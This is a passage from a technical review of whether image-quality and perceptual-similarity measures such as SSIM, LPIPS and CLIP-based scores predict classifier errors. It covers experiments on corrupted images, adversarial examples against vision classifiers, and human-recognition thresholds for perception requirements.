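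Even a measure that ordered only the severities within each corruption correctly, and merged the 15 lists at random, should do better than this. The calculation from the COCO experiment, repeated for 15 lists, gives it an expected rank correlation of

$$\rho_{\text{expected}}=\frac{320.9}{468.7}=0.68$$

All twelve correlations in the table are far below 0.68, so for some corruptions the scores probably stay level or move the wrong way as severity increases. Total variation, for example, rises with noise, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more, and falls with blur, which makes them more alike, yet accuracy falls under both. A full-reference measure has an advantage here because noise and blur both make the image differ more from its original.

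For single images, an AUC of 0.567 is only slightly better than guessing. If the scores of correctly and wrongly labelled photographs followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would differ by 0.24 standard deviations.

Drenkow and Unberath also report cross-entropy, which penalises the regression for giving a high probability to the wrong outcome. For ResNet34 it is 0.663 with ARNIQA, whose AUC is no better than guessing, and 0.647 with CLIP-IQA, the best of the four. Fitting a separate regression for each of the 1,000 classes did not help much either, with an average AUC of 0.565.

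### What the causal argument establishes

Drenkow and Unberath say these results confirm their causal argument. In their causal diagram, no arrow links the quality score to correctness, and every path between the two passes through the image. Under the rules of such diagrams, the score and correctness are therefore independent given the image.

Drenkow and Unberath assume that the image fixes the true label, and that the score and the prediction involve no chance. The score is then a function $q(X)$ of the image $X$, and correctness is another function, $m(X)$. Once the image is fixed, both are constants, so they are trivially independent. The standard decomposition of a covariance separates this from how they vary together across images:

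$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q,M)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Q,M\mid X)\big]}_{=\,0}+\mathrm{Cov}\big(q(X),\,m(X)\big)$$

The argument makes the first term zero but does not constrain the second. For example, a classifier might be right exactly when a photograph's average brightness is above 50, and a quality score might report that brightness. The score would predict every error, with an AUC of 1, even though the classifier and the score are independent given the image.

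Another step in the argument has the same gap. Drenkow and Unberath calculate the average causal effect of the score on correctness, which is how much accuracy would change if someone could set the score to a different value without changing the image. This effect is zero, but the score could still predict accuracy, just as a barometer predicts rain even though moving its needle by hand does not change the weather.

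Drenkow and Unberath acknowledge that the image affects both the quality score and whether the model is correct, and that the two can be related. They still conclude that, without further assumptions, the usual quality measures should not predict performance. This does not follow, because the diagram gives no reason either to expect a correlation or to rule one out.

They also write that shared visual features would make score and correctness dependent even given the image. Their own assumptions rule this out, because fixing the image also fixes its features. A classifier's confidence is also a function of the image, so it is just as independent of correctness given the image, yet for ResNet34 it predicts correctness with an AUC of 0.85. Shared features can still explain why one score correlates with accuracy across images and another does not. The experiment is therefore the only evidence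 against the four quality measures, and it covers no others.

### SSIM and LPIPS on single photographs

Drenkow and Unberath did not test any full-reference measures. In an appendix, they add the original photograph to their diagram and reach the same conclusion about these measures, with the same gap.

Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, did test such measures, though not CW-SSIM. They took 5,000 high-quality ImageNet photographs and applied ten corruptions, most of them also in ImageNet-C. Each corruption had five severities, chosen separately for the main object and the background, which gave 250 versions of each photograph. Forty classifiers labelled every version. A version's accuracy score is the share of classifiers that labelled it correctly, with better classifiers counting for more. Its consistency score is the share that gave it the same label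 they gave the original. The table shows Spearman correlations across individual images.

| Measure | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| SSIM | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| LPIPS | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| DISTS | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Network trained on such images | 0.66 | 0.77 |

SSIM and LPIPS are thus weak predictors for single photographs as well. Classifiers largely agree on which photographs are harder, so disagreement among them cannot be the main reason. When Wang, Zhang and Lin repeatedly split the 40 classifiers at random into groups of 32 and 8, the two groups' accuracy scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91.

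Every measure predicts consistency better than accuracy. The same was true for object detectors, for which LPIPS had a correlation of 0.62 with consistency and 0.41 with accuracy. Some photographs are misclassified by many classifiers even before corruption. On a mildly altered copy of such a photograph, accuracy is low despite the high similarity score, but consistency can still be high.

SSIM and LPIPS also predict classifier performance less well when the corruption is stronger in the background than on the main object. Their correlations with performance were 0.17 and 0.19 in that case, compared with 0.46 and 0.51 when the corruption was equally strong everywhere. Both measures average over the whole picture, so a corrupted background worsens the score even if the main object is still clear.

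The last row of the table shows the result for a no-reference network that Wang, Zhang and Lin trained to predict the classifiers' performance. It was tested on new photographs with the same ten corruptions used in training, so its 0.66 may not carry over to other kinds of damage. The trained measures were also least reliable for slight corruptions, which is a problem for an engineer setting a limit, who needs to know where slight damage becomes harmful.

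### Confidence as a quality score

Drenkow and Unberath's remedy is to replace general image quality with a score that depends on the task. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Three summaries of this output can serve as confidence: the highest probability, the highest logit, and the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

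Entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty. It is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many classes.

The fairest test takes the confidence from one network and the errors from another. Drenkow and Unberath say their main table uses this test, but its figures match the appendix's rows for each network's confidence in its own answers. The table below shows these figures alongside the appendix's figures for separate networks, both for the highest probability.

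| Errors of | Confidence of | Spearman (75 conditions) | AUC (single images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-B | ResNet34 | 0.926 | 0.719 |
| ConvNext-B | Swin-B | 0.797 | 0.791 |
| ConvNext-B | ConvNext-B | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| ResNet34 | ConvNext-B | 0.930 | 0.801 |
| ResNet34 | Swin-B | 0.825 | 0.774 |
| ResNet34 | ResNet34 | 0.977 | 0.850 |
| Swin-B | ConvNext-B | 0.834 | 0.791 |
| Swin-B | ResNet34 | 0.897 | 0.716 |
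| Swin-B | Swin-B | 0.732 | 0.807 |

Even the lowest AUC, 0.716, is well above the 0.599 of the best quality measure, probably because confidence also reflects what the picture contains. A half-hidden dog is hard to classify even in a sharp photograph, and Drenkow and Unberath note that difficulty depends on content and composition as well as quality.

ResNet34's confidence ranks the 75 conditions by ConvNext-B's performance better than Swin-B's confidence does, but it is worse at identifying which single images ConvNext-B gets wrong. It also ranks the conditions by Swin-B's performance better than Swin-B's own confidence does, perhaps because Swin-B's confidence stays high under some corruptions that cause it many errors. An engineer who chose a score by its group-level correlation could therefore choose the one that is worse at detecting errors on individual frames.

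A network's own confidence predicts its errors on individual images better than any other network's confidence does, and it requires no extra computation. A similarity score is worth adding only if it catches errors that this confidence misses.

### The same network with different words

Drenkow and Unberath want to judge a collection of images before anyone has trained a classifier for it, and then no such confidence exists. They use CLIP instead. Their method has three steps:

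1. Give CLIP the names of all the classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, and let it turn each name into a list of numbers.
2. Turn the photograph into a list of the same length and calculate its cosine similarity with every class name.
3. Treat these similarities as logits, convert them into probabilities, and take the highest similarity, the highest probability or the entropy as the score.

The score is "zero-shot" because CLIP needs no training on labelled examples of these classes. Like the quality measures, the score requires neither the original photograph nor the true label.

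| Errors of | Zero-shot score | Spearman | AUC as reported | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-B | Highest probability | 0.937 | 0.602 | 0.677 |
| ConvNext-B | Entropy | 0.906 | 0.349 | 0.677 |
| ConvNext-B | Highest similarity | 0.783 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| ResNet34 | Highest probability | 0.959 | 0.368 | 0.663 |
| ResNet34 | Entropy | 0.945 | 0.666 | 0.663 |
| ResNet34 | Highest similarity | 0.820 | 0.692 | 0.609 |
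| Swin-B | Highest probability | 0.935 | 0.601 | 0.676 |
| Swin-B | Entropy | 0.904 | 0.354 | 0.676 |
| Swin-B | Highest similarity | 0.743 | 0.672 | 0.633 |

CLIP-IQA also starts from CLIP but uses words about quality instead of class names. For ConvNext-B, replacing the quality words with class names raises the rank correlation from 0.378 to as much as 0.937, and the AUC from 0.567 to as much as 0.675. This comparison is the best support for Drenkow and Unberath's view that a score has to account for the task.

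The advantage remained in a more realistic mixture, in which only 1% to 20% of the photographs were corrupted, and none above severity 3. There, the highest similarity had an average AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for CLIP-IQA.

Three of the reported AUCs are far below 0.5. Two of them are for entropy and seem to be low because of the score's direction, since high entropy means uncertainty and should go with errors. Reversing the score changes 0.349 to 0.651. For ResNet34, however, the low AUC is for the highest probability, while entropy has an AUC of 0.666. It is very unlikely that CLIP's confidence predicts errors for ResNet34 but correct answers for the other two classifiers.

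Logistic regression should also have determined the direction of the scores by itself, because it gives a negative slope to a score that is higher for errors. However, the cross-entropies for both the highest probability and entropy are about as high as with an uninformative quality measure, which suggests that the regression hardly used these scores.

The size of the numbers is a probable cause. Suppose the best class has a similarity of 0.30 and the other 999 have 0.15. Without any scaling, the highest probability is

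$$\frac{e^{0.30}}{e^{0.30}+999\,e^{0.15}}\approx0.0012$$

and if all the similarities were equal it would be 0.0010. Common regression software discourages steep slopes, and a score that varies by 0.0002 needs a very steep one. The fitted slope then stays close to zero, and its sign can come out wrong.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so reversing the scores behind the three low values raises them above 0.5. Across the three classifiers, the AUC is then 0.60 to 0.63 for the highest probability, 0.65 to 0.67 for entropy, and 0.67 to 0.69 for the highest similarity. A wrong sign is the most plausible explanation for the low values because the classifiers agree closely.

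### How 0.937 and 0.602 fit together

For ConvNext-B, CLIP's highest probability ranks the 75 conditions almost perfectly but is a weak predictor for single photographs, with an AUC of 0.602. If the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified images follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this AUC means that their averages are 0.37 standard deviations apart, so the two groups overlap heavily.

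Averaging removes most of this overlap. Suppose the typical scores under fog and under frost differ by one twentieth of a standard deviation. For two single photographs, one from each condition, the difference is almost useless, because the photograph from the higher-scoring condition has the higher score in only 51.4% of pairs. With 50,000 separate photographs in each condition, the uncertainty of the difference between the averages is

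$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{50{,}000}}\approx0.006$$

standard deviations, about an eighth of the difference itself. ImageNet-C uses the same 50,000 photographs in every condition, which makes the comparison more exact still.

This correlation is better evidence than the equally high correlations within a single compression series, because it covers 15 different corruptions and is well above the 0.68 expected from random merging. An engineer could use the score to decide whether to test fog or frosted glass first, but not to discard single frames, because a wrongly labelled photograph scores higher than a correctly labelled one in about 40% of pairs.

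Drenkow and Unberath also tried to separate the effect of the damage from that of the content. When they fitted a separate regression to the 76 versions of each photograph, including the original, the zero-shot scores generally had the highest average AUC. When they fitted a separate regression to each class, all the scores were barely better than guessing. The zero-shot scores may therefore do well over all images partly because they separate easy classes from hard ones, although badly fitted regressions could also have lowered the class-by-class results.

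### Accuracy and human similarity judgements

Drenkow and Unberath conclude that quality measures and classifiers probably respond to different visual features. Zhang and colleagues' work on LPIPS had suggested a closer connection, because the networks they tested that were better classifiers also tended to match human similarity judgements better. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) found in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* that this trend holds only up to moderate classification accuracy.

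They trained 722 ImageNet classifiers of five designs, varying the depth, width, training time and other settings. The training images were 64×64 pixels, the same size as the patches in Zhang and colleagues' collection of judgements. They calculated a distance from each network as in LPIPS, but without fitted weights, and scored it on Zhang and colleagues' main test. An untrained network gets 64.3 on this test, and a human judge would get 73.9.

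The best scores came from networks that labelled only 20% to 40% of ImageNet's images correctly. Among networks with their standard training settings, ResNet-6, a very shallow one, scored highest with 69.1. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-6, better classifiers matched people's judgements less well, with a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and score. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, scored 68.5, and EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2. ResNet-200 scored 67.6, about the same as a three-layer network whose accuracy was 45 percentage points lower.

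Training time had a similar effect within a single network. ResNet-50's score peaked at 69.7 after the first few passes through the training images and dropped to 68.2 by the end of training, while its accuracy kept rising.

Kumar and colleagues looked for a cause but did not find one. A network's sensitivity to distortion did not correlate with its score, so reduced sensitivity in accurate networks did not explain the pattern. Comparing whole-image summaries instead of matching positions raised the scores, but the pattern remained. Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but did not close it. Fitting weights to human choices, as LPIPS does, reduced the gap from 1.5 points to 0.8.

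The differences are small, and the test involves no classification errors, so it cannot be used to predict which corrupted photographs a network will get wrong. But it weakens one argument for human-based thresholds, which is that classifiers' features will become more like the ones people use as the classifiers improve.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding to vision transformers by comparing their internal distances with viewers' ratings of 3,000 distorted photographs. Agreement with the ratings was lower for larger models, for models trained more times on each image, and for models trained with stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Raising the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference.

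In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, the same researchers (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed one CLIP network through 65 rounds of training. Its agreement with human ratings peaked early and then declined, while its accuracy rose and it lost a smaller share of that accuracy to noise. Over the course of training, agreement with the ratings correlated at −0.80 with accuracy and 0.84 with sensitivity to noise. Any two quantities that drift during training will correlate, so these coefficients do not show that one change caused the other. But the network matched human ratings best at a stage when it was most sensitive to noise, so close agreement with such ratings is not a sign of robustness.

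How closely the models of 2026 agree with people depends on the kind of judgement. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares recent vision networks' judgements with people's on fine visual similarity and on coarse similarity, which concerns the kind of thing a picture shows. The networks generally agreed less with people on coarse similarity. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tests whether 15 vision networks and 30 larger models, most of them vision-language models, group marks and objects as people do. Some of the closed commercial models combined high accuracy with close agreement with people, but many did not, and human-like grouping on one task did not carry over to others.

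## Small changes designed to cause errors

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to make a model err, although people see little or no change. Such images show that a high SSIM or a low LPIPS does not guarantee a correct prediction, even from classifiers trained to resist them. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of fog, blur and compression, which are not tuned to cause errors.

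### Pixel distance and what people see

Anyone who looks for adversarial examples has to limit the change, because replacing a dog with a cat would change the label for a good reason. Most researchers limit the pixel distance. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines three common versions:

- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is the square root of the summed squared differences.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

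Building on a 2018 paper by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, Hameed and György (2021) argue in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* that a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because a shift too small to notice can change many pixel values a lot. It is not sufficient because, as with Wang and colleagues' boat photographs, changes of the same size can affect an image's appearance very differently. Hameed and György show this with two altered copies of a handwritten 3, both of which a classifier got wrong. The table also gives $L_1$, the sum of the absolute differences.

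| Method | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | SSIM | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, which limits $L_1$ and $L_2$ | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 | Almost unrecognisable |
| Elastic net, then improved for SSIM | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 | Easy to read |

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a similar example. Some pairs of different digits are closer in $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ distance than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

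### Changes limited by SSIM

Hameed and György therefore limited SSIM instead. For an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labels correctly, they looked for an altered image $x'$ with

$$f(x')\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\ge\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is the lowest similarity allowed. They tested one classifier for MNIST digits and three for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. All four were defended models, whose developers had trained them on altered images to make them more robust.

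The kind of change used in the MNIST classifier's training caused errors on only 7% of the test digits. The SSIM-based methods caused errors on all or nearly all of them, and no altered digit had an SSIM below 0.5. Even with a minimum SSIM of 0.8, these methods caused errors on more than 80% of the digits.

Hameed and György first measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that could change each pixel value only by a limited amount. The table shows the lower accuracy from two versions of this attack.

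| Defence | Unaltered | Changes up to 8/255 | Changes up to 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| A cheaper version of it | 86.1% | 47.0% | 8.4% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 59.6% | 47.0% |

In a few of the most heavily altered photographs, an aeroplane or deer had come to look like a frog, dog or bird, so the new label was reasonable, though it is counted as an error in the last column. Hameed and György judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 is enough to keep the class recognisable. Counting only images above this level barely reduced the attack's success, so heavily altered images explain few of the errors.

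The SSIM-based methods, which had no pixel limit, caused errors on all 1,000 sampled photographs for each of the three defences. For feature scattering, the strongest defence against the pixel-limited attack, only 0.65% of the successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, so accepting every image above that threshold would have let through more than 99% of them. At a minimum SSIM of 0.9, the success rate was 20 percentage points higher than for elastic net, which Hameed and György describe as a relative improvement of almost 30%. These figures imply a success rate of roughly 90%, so even a strict SSIM threshold would have offered little protection.

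The experiment shows that a classifier can fail on images that score well and whose subject is still clear, but it does not show that the changes were invisible. Hameed and György found that people can see some changes even at an SSIM of 0.95 or more, and they judged the images by eye, without a panel of viewers. They also averaged SSIM over the colour channels, which they say gives relatively high values on CIFAR-10. They cite Sharif and colleagues' finding that measures like SSIM handle shifts and rotations poorly.

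The attack method *DASH* (2025) caused more errors than an earlier perceptual method and scored better on SSIM and LPIPS. It also worked against defences not used in its design.

### How small changes mislead LPIPS

LPIPS matches human similarity judgements better than SSIM, so it might seem a better limit. But it compares the activations of a neural network, and carefully chosen changes can alter these activations just as they can alter a classifier's output. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, showed this with two tests on 30 photographs:

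1. They searched for images that looked very different from the original but had no higher LPIPS than a slightly noisy copy. Measured by $L_2$, the images they found were on average 16.2 times as far from the original as the noisy copy was.
2. They searched for images with a high LPIPS but a small pixel distance. LPIPS rose to 3.1 times the average for two different photographs, although the change was hard to see.

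Both figures are for LPIPS based on the network VGG. To explain them, Kettunen and colleagues examined how LPIPS responds to a very small change $v$ in an image $x_0$:

$$d(x_0,x_0+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the LPIPS distance grows in response to each pattern of pixel changes. The largest response was on average about 112 million times the smallest. Pixel changes of the same size can therefore produce very different LPIPS distances, depending on their pattern.

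Kettunen and colleagues instead proposed E-LPIPS, which applies the same random shift, mirroring, recolouring and shrinking to both images, calculates a version of LPIPS, and averages the result over many random draws. With E-LPIPS, the two figures fell from 16.2 to 3.0 and from 3.1 to 0.63. On Zhang and colleagues' main test, E-LPIPS scored 69.2%, while two ordinary versions of LPIPS scored 68.7% and 70.1%. Kettunen and colleagues do not claim to have proved that E-LPIPS will resist other attacks.

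Newer measures have the same weakness. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared one version of CLIP with people's choices of which of two images was more like a reference image. The model agreed with people in 85.1% of cases, but in 0.0% after the researchers changed the reference image's pixel values by at most 4/255.

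Training CLIP to resist such changes raised agreement to 91.1% on unaltered images and 71.8% on attacked ones. But agreement under attack was still only 20.3% on Zhang and colleagues' patches. The better agreement on unaltered images complicates Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' finding that CLIP matched human ratings best when it was most sensitive to noise. Training a network to resist deliberate changes can apparently bring it closer to human judgement, at least for the kinds of similarity in these collections.

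### LPIPS as a yardstick for attacks

*Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?* (Bezirganyan, 2023) tested whether LPIPS could compare different kinds of attacks on a classifier when the attacks were not aimed at LPIPS itself. Some attacks limit the change to each pixel, while others limit the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. These limits have different units, so researchers would benefit from a common scale of visibility.

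Bezirganyan altered photographs from ten ImageNet classes so that the classifier VGG-16 misclassified them. For comparison, he took the change tailored to one photograph and added it to another, which VGG-16 usually still labelled correctly. He reasoned that if LPIPS measured only how visible a change is, the tailored and transplanted changes should have similar scores.

For the pixel-limited attack, the gap between the two sets of scores depended on the network inside LPIPS. Measured as the average amount scores would have to move for the sets to match, the gap was 0.181 when LPIPS also used VGG-16 but only 0.005 when it used AlexNet. For two Wasserstein attacks, the gap was large even with AlexNet, at 0.157 and 0.513. Bezirganyan concludes that attacks on a classifier can also distort LPIPS scores, so researchers cannot use LPIPS to compare attacks and still need to ask people.

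The evidence is convincing when LPIPS and the classifier use the same network, but weaker otherwise. Bezirganyan acknowledges that a change may be more or less visible in another photograph, and he did not ask viewers to rate the images. In one of the Wasserstein attacks, images with an LPIPS below 0.2 looked almost identical to the originals, while those above 0.2 were obviously damaged, as we would expect if LPIPS measures how visible a change is.

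In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) collected about 14,000 of people's responses to 2,800 pairs of images from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Participants took the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used for LPIPS. The average LPIPS of an attack, calculated with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

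This is a group-level correlation, and the study did not include Wasserstein attacks. LPIPS may therefore rank many kinds of attack by average visibility, but Kettunen and colleagues' images show that it can be badly wrong about a particular picture. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) rightly treats a lower LPIPS or DISTS only as less measured distortion, not as proof that people cannot see the change.

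### Faces that only the network recognises

The opposite failure also occurs. Zakharov, Kuznetsov and Frontoni (2024), in *Unrecognizable Yet Identifiable*, distorted photographs to stop people recognising the face while still letting a face-recognition network identify it. They wanted login systems to store the distorted picture, which would reveal little if stolen.

The recognition network, FaceNet, turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person should give similar lists. Zakharov and colleagues trained a second network to change a photograph as much as possible while keeping FaceNet's list nearly the same. They then compared new, undistorted photographs with the stored pictures.

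| Stored pictures | Recall | F1 score | Errors in 2,400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original faces | 94.2% | 93.8% | 150 |
| Distorted faces | 95.2% | 95.2% | 115 |

FaceNet recognized the distorted faces at least as well as the undistorted ones. For ten well-known people, the average pixel distance between a photograph and its distorted version was 0.26 to 0.32, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 between undistorted photographs. An engineer who used a pixel-distance threshold would reject pictures that FaceNet handles well.

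Zakharov and colleagues give these distances as a scaled $L_2$, not as SSIM. When they trained the second network to lower SSIM, it tended to keep the face's outlines, so people could still recognise it. A low SSIM therefore does not prove that a face is unrecognisable. Their claim that people cannot recognise the final pictures rests on example images, and they report no measured human recognition rate to compare with FaceNet's.

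### Training against changes that people barely see

If LPIPS roughly tracks visibility, developers could train a classifier on the most damaging images within an LPIPS limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this with 100 ImageNet classes. They tested the classifier on five other kinds of attack, including pixel-limited changes, small local movements, recolouring and changes to JPEG data. The third column below shows the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly under all five attacks.

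| Changes used in training | Unaltered images | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS-limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Limited by $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Limited by $L_2$ | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Limited by LPIPS | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training with an LPIPS limit protected the classifier best, although it had not trained on any of the five attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that different kinds of change have similar LPIPS values when they are about equally visible, while their pixel distances vary widely. One LPIPS limit can therefore cover many kinds of change. But the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 16.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Even within the LPIPS limit, the strongest attack made it fail on almost all images.

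Training with an LPIPS limit also helped on the ordinary corruptions of ImageNet-C, where it gave a lower relative error than other adversarial training. Relative error counts only the errors that corruption adds, so a classifier that is less accurate on uncorrupted photographs can have a lower relative error than an ordinary classifier and still label fewer corrupted photographs correctly.

Searches found no 2025 or 2026 results for classifiers trained with an LPIPS limit. Croce and colleagues limited pixel changes during training instead. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined whether larger training sets help against changes that preserve an image's meaning, such as geometric masks and artistic versions. Robustness grew only logarithmically with the amount of data, so each tenfold increase added about the same gain. Data quality and model size mattered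 more than the training method.

### A guarantee and a forecast

An engineer can mean two different things by a safe similarity threshold $\tau$. For a similarity measure $S$, a guarantee covers every possible altered image:

$$S(x,x')\ge\tau\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x'$$

A forecast covers only the images that her camera is likely to produce. With $y$ as the true label, it might be

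$$P\big(f(x')=y\;\big|\;S(x,x')\ge\tau\big)\ge0.95$$

A single adversarial example disproves a guarantee that a model will correctly label every image above a similarity threshold. It has almost no effect on a forecast that the model will correctly label most such images, because rain and sensor noise are very unlikely to produce the exact pattern needed to fool a particular network on a particular photograph. If a classifier correctly labels 960 of 1,000 foggy frames above the threshold, the forecast holds for those frames, even if someone could make an altered copy of each one that the classifier would mislabel.

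The changes in Bezirganyan's pixel-limited attack were far more effective on the images they were tailored to. They caused errors on 99% of those images. When they were added to other photographs, VGG-16 made errors on 7.2%, some of which it might have made anyway.

A simple model helps explain the difference. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, all with weights of size $w$, and every value changes by $\epsilon$. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, it moves by $150{,}528\,\epsilon w$. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and it typically moves by

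$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\;\epsilon w\approx388\,\epsilon w$$

The tailored change has 388 times the effect, although both changes have the same $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they also add up many small contributions.

A model that is robust to tiny worst-case changes may not be robust to visible natural variation, such as different lighting or weather, and vice versa. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore treats the two separately and develops training methods specifically for natural variation.

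Forecasting a model's performance from image similarity still requires separate evidence. Ordinary noise that people could not see has also changed a detector's output, and SSIM and LPIPS only weakly predicted performance on single corrupted photographs. Adversarial examples show that the engineer cannot infer a model's error rate from what people notice, because its output can change when people see no difference and stay the same when they see a severe one. She has to measure the error rate on images like those her camera will record.

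Even a well-tested forecast fails if someone has a reason to cause errors. Croce and colleagues give the example of a filter that compares new pictures with known unsafe ones. People trying to get a picture past it will look for the rare changes that work, so the error rate on ordinary uploads is a poor predictor of how often they will succeed.

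## Thresholds set from human recognition

An engineer can find how much a picture can be changed before people stop recognising what it shows, and require the model to cope with every change up to that point. This threshold sets what the model should tolerate but does not predict where it will fail, so the engineer still has to test the model.

The argument for this approach is that a car's vision program takes over a task from a human driver, so if a driver can recognise a pedestrian through light frost on the windscreen, the program should too. Because the threshold depends only on the images and how well people recognise them, an engineer can set it before choosing a detector and keep it when she replaces the detector. She could not do this with a threshold fitted to one model's recorded errors.

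### A visibility limit for one street photograph

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposes requirements for two kinds of image change, those that people cannot see and visible ones that leave objects recognisable. If people cannot see a change, they give the same answer with or without it, so the model should too. For each kind of visible change, developers have to show separately that people's answers stay the same.

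The 2020 paper demonstrates the idea by adding noise of increasing variance to one street photograph. Hu and colleagues used the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), a full-reference measure, to decide whether the noise was visible. VSNR returns infinity when it classes a change as invisible, which it did up to a variance of 0.067. The detector YOLOv4 should therefore have given the same output up to that level, but at a variance of only 0.001 it labelled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original.

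One such case is enough to show that YOLOv4 does not meet the requirement. But the limit is doubtful because no viewers checked it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common in image software, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26, or 66 levels on the usual 255-point scale. People would easily see noise this strong, and it is stronger than any in Maheshwari's test, where the highest standard deviation was 51. The noise that changed YOLOv4's output had a standard deviation of about 8 levels, which might still be faintly visible in a clear sky.

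### Visual change as lost information

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced the visibility limit with one based on recognition, which they measured with about 2,000 people. They needed a common scale for the strength of a change because the same setting affects photographs differently. For example, brightening can reveal a car in a dark photograph but hide one in a pale photograph.

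Their scale, visual change, is 1 minus VIF, the estimated share of the original's visual information that survives. There are two exceptions:

$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')>1\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For Sheikh and Bovik's example pictures, this gives 0.90 for the JPEG-compressed one, 0.93 for the blurred one and 0 for the contrast-enhanced one, whose VIF is 1.10.

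The first exception sets the visual change to 0 when VSNR classes it as invisible, so it depends on the measure that apparently failed on the street photograph. The second does the same when a change improves the picture according to VIF, because Hu and colleagues reason that such changes do not make recognition harder for people. A visual change of 0 is always within the limit, so a model has to tolerate every contrast enhancement with a VIF above 1.

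Because VIF treats every change as a local gain plus noise, the method covers blur, noise and compression but not shifts, rotations or scaling.

### How viewers' answers became thresholds

Hu and colleagues chose realistic transformations using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries, excluding those that a single altered image cannot represent, such as changes over time. Of 50 transformations in two public software collections, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of these could be varied continuously. They then kept one transformation per entry, which left eight for the experiment.

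For each of the eight transformations, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of images, each consisting of an ImageNet photograph and an altered copy. Five people labelled each image, which gave 40,000 answers for altered images and 40,000 for originals. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. The viewer then chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

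The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a network fair, but it means the limits describe what people recognise at a glance. A driver can often look for longer, and would probably recognise some cars that these viewers missed.

Hu and colleagues turned the answers into a threshold in four steps:

1. Calculate the visual change for each pair and sort the pairs into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1.
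2. Calculate the share of correct answers in each interval and smooth the resulting curve.
3. Compare each interval with the originals in a one-sided binomial test. This gives the probability of so few correct answers if people were still as accurate as on the originals.
4. Take the threshold $t_c$ from the first interval in which accuracy is significantly lower.

The range from 0 to the threshold is the human-tolerated range. A second threshold, $t_p$, marks the point beyond which answers for the altered image agree less with answers for the original than they do for the least altered 5% of pairs. Nobody saw both versions, so this compares different people's answers, and some of the disagreement has nothing to do with the alteration.

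The test needs more answers to detect a smaller decline. Suppose people are right on 95% of originals. With 100 answers in an interval, 91 correct answers give a p-value of 0.063, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, while 90 give 0.028, which is. With 1,000 answers, a fall to 93.5% would be significant. A larger experiment could therefore give a lower threshold even if people's eyesight were the same. The binomial test also treats all answers as independent, although five people labelled each image and are likely to make mistakes on the same difficult images.

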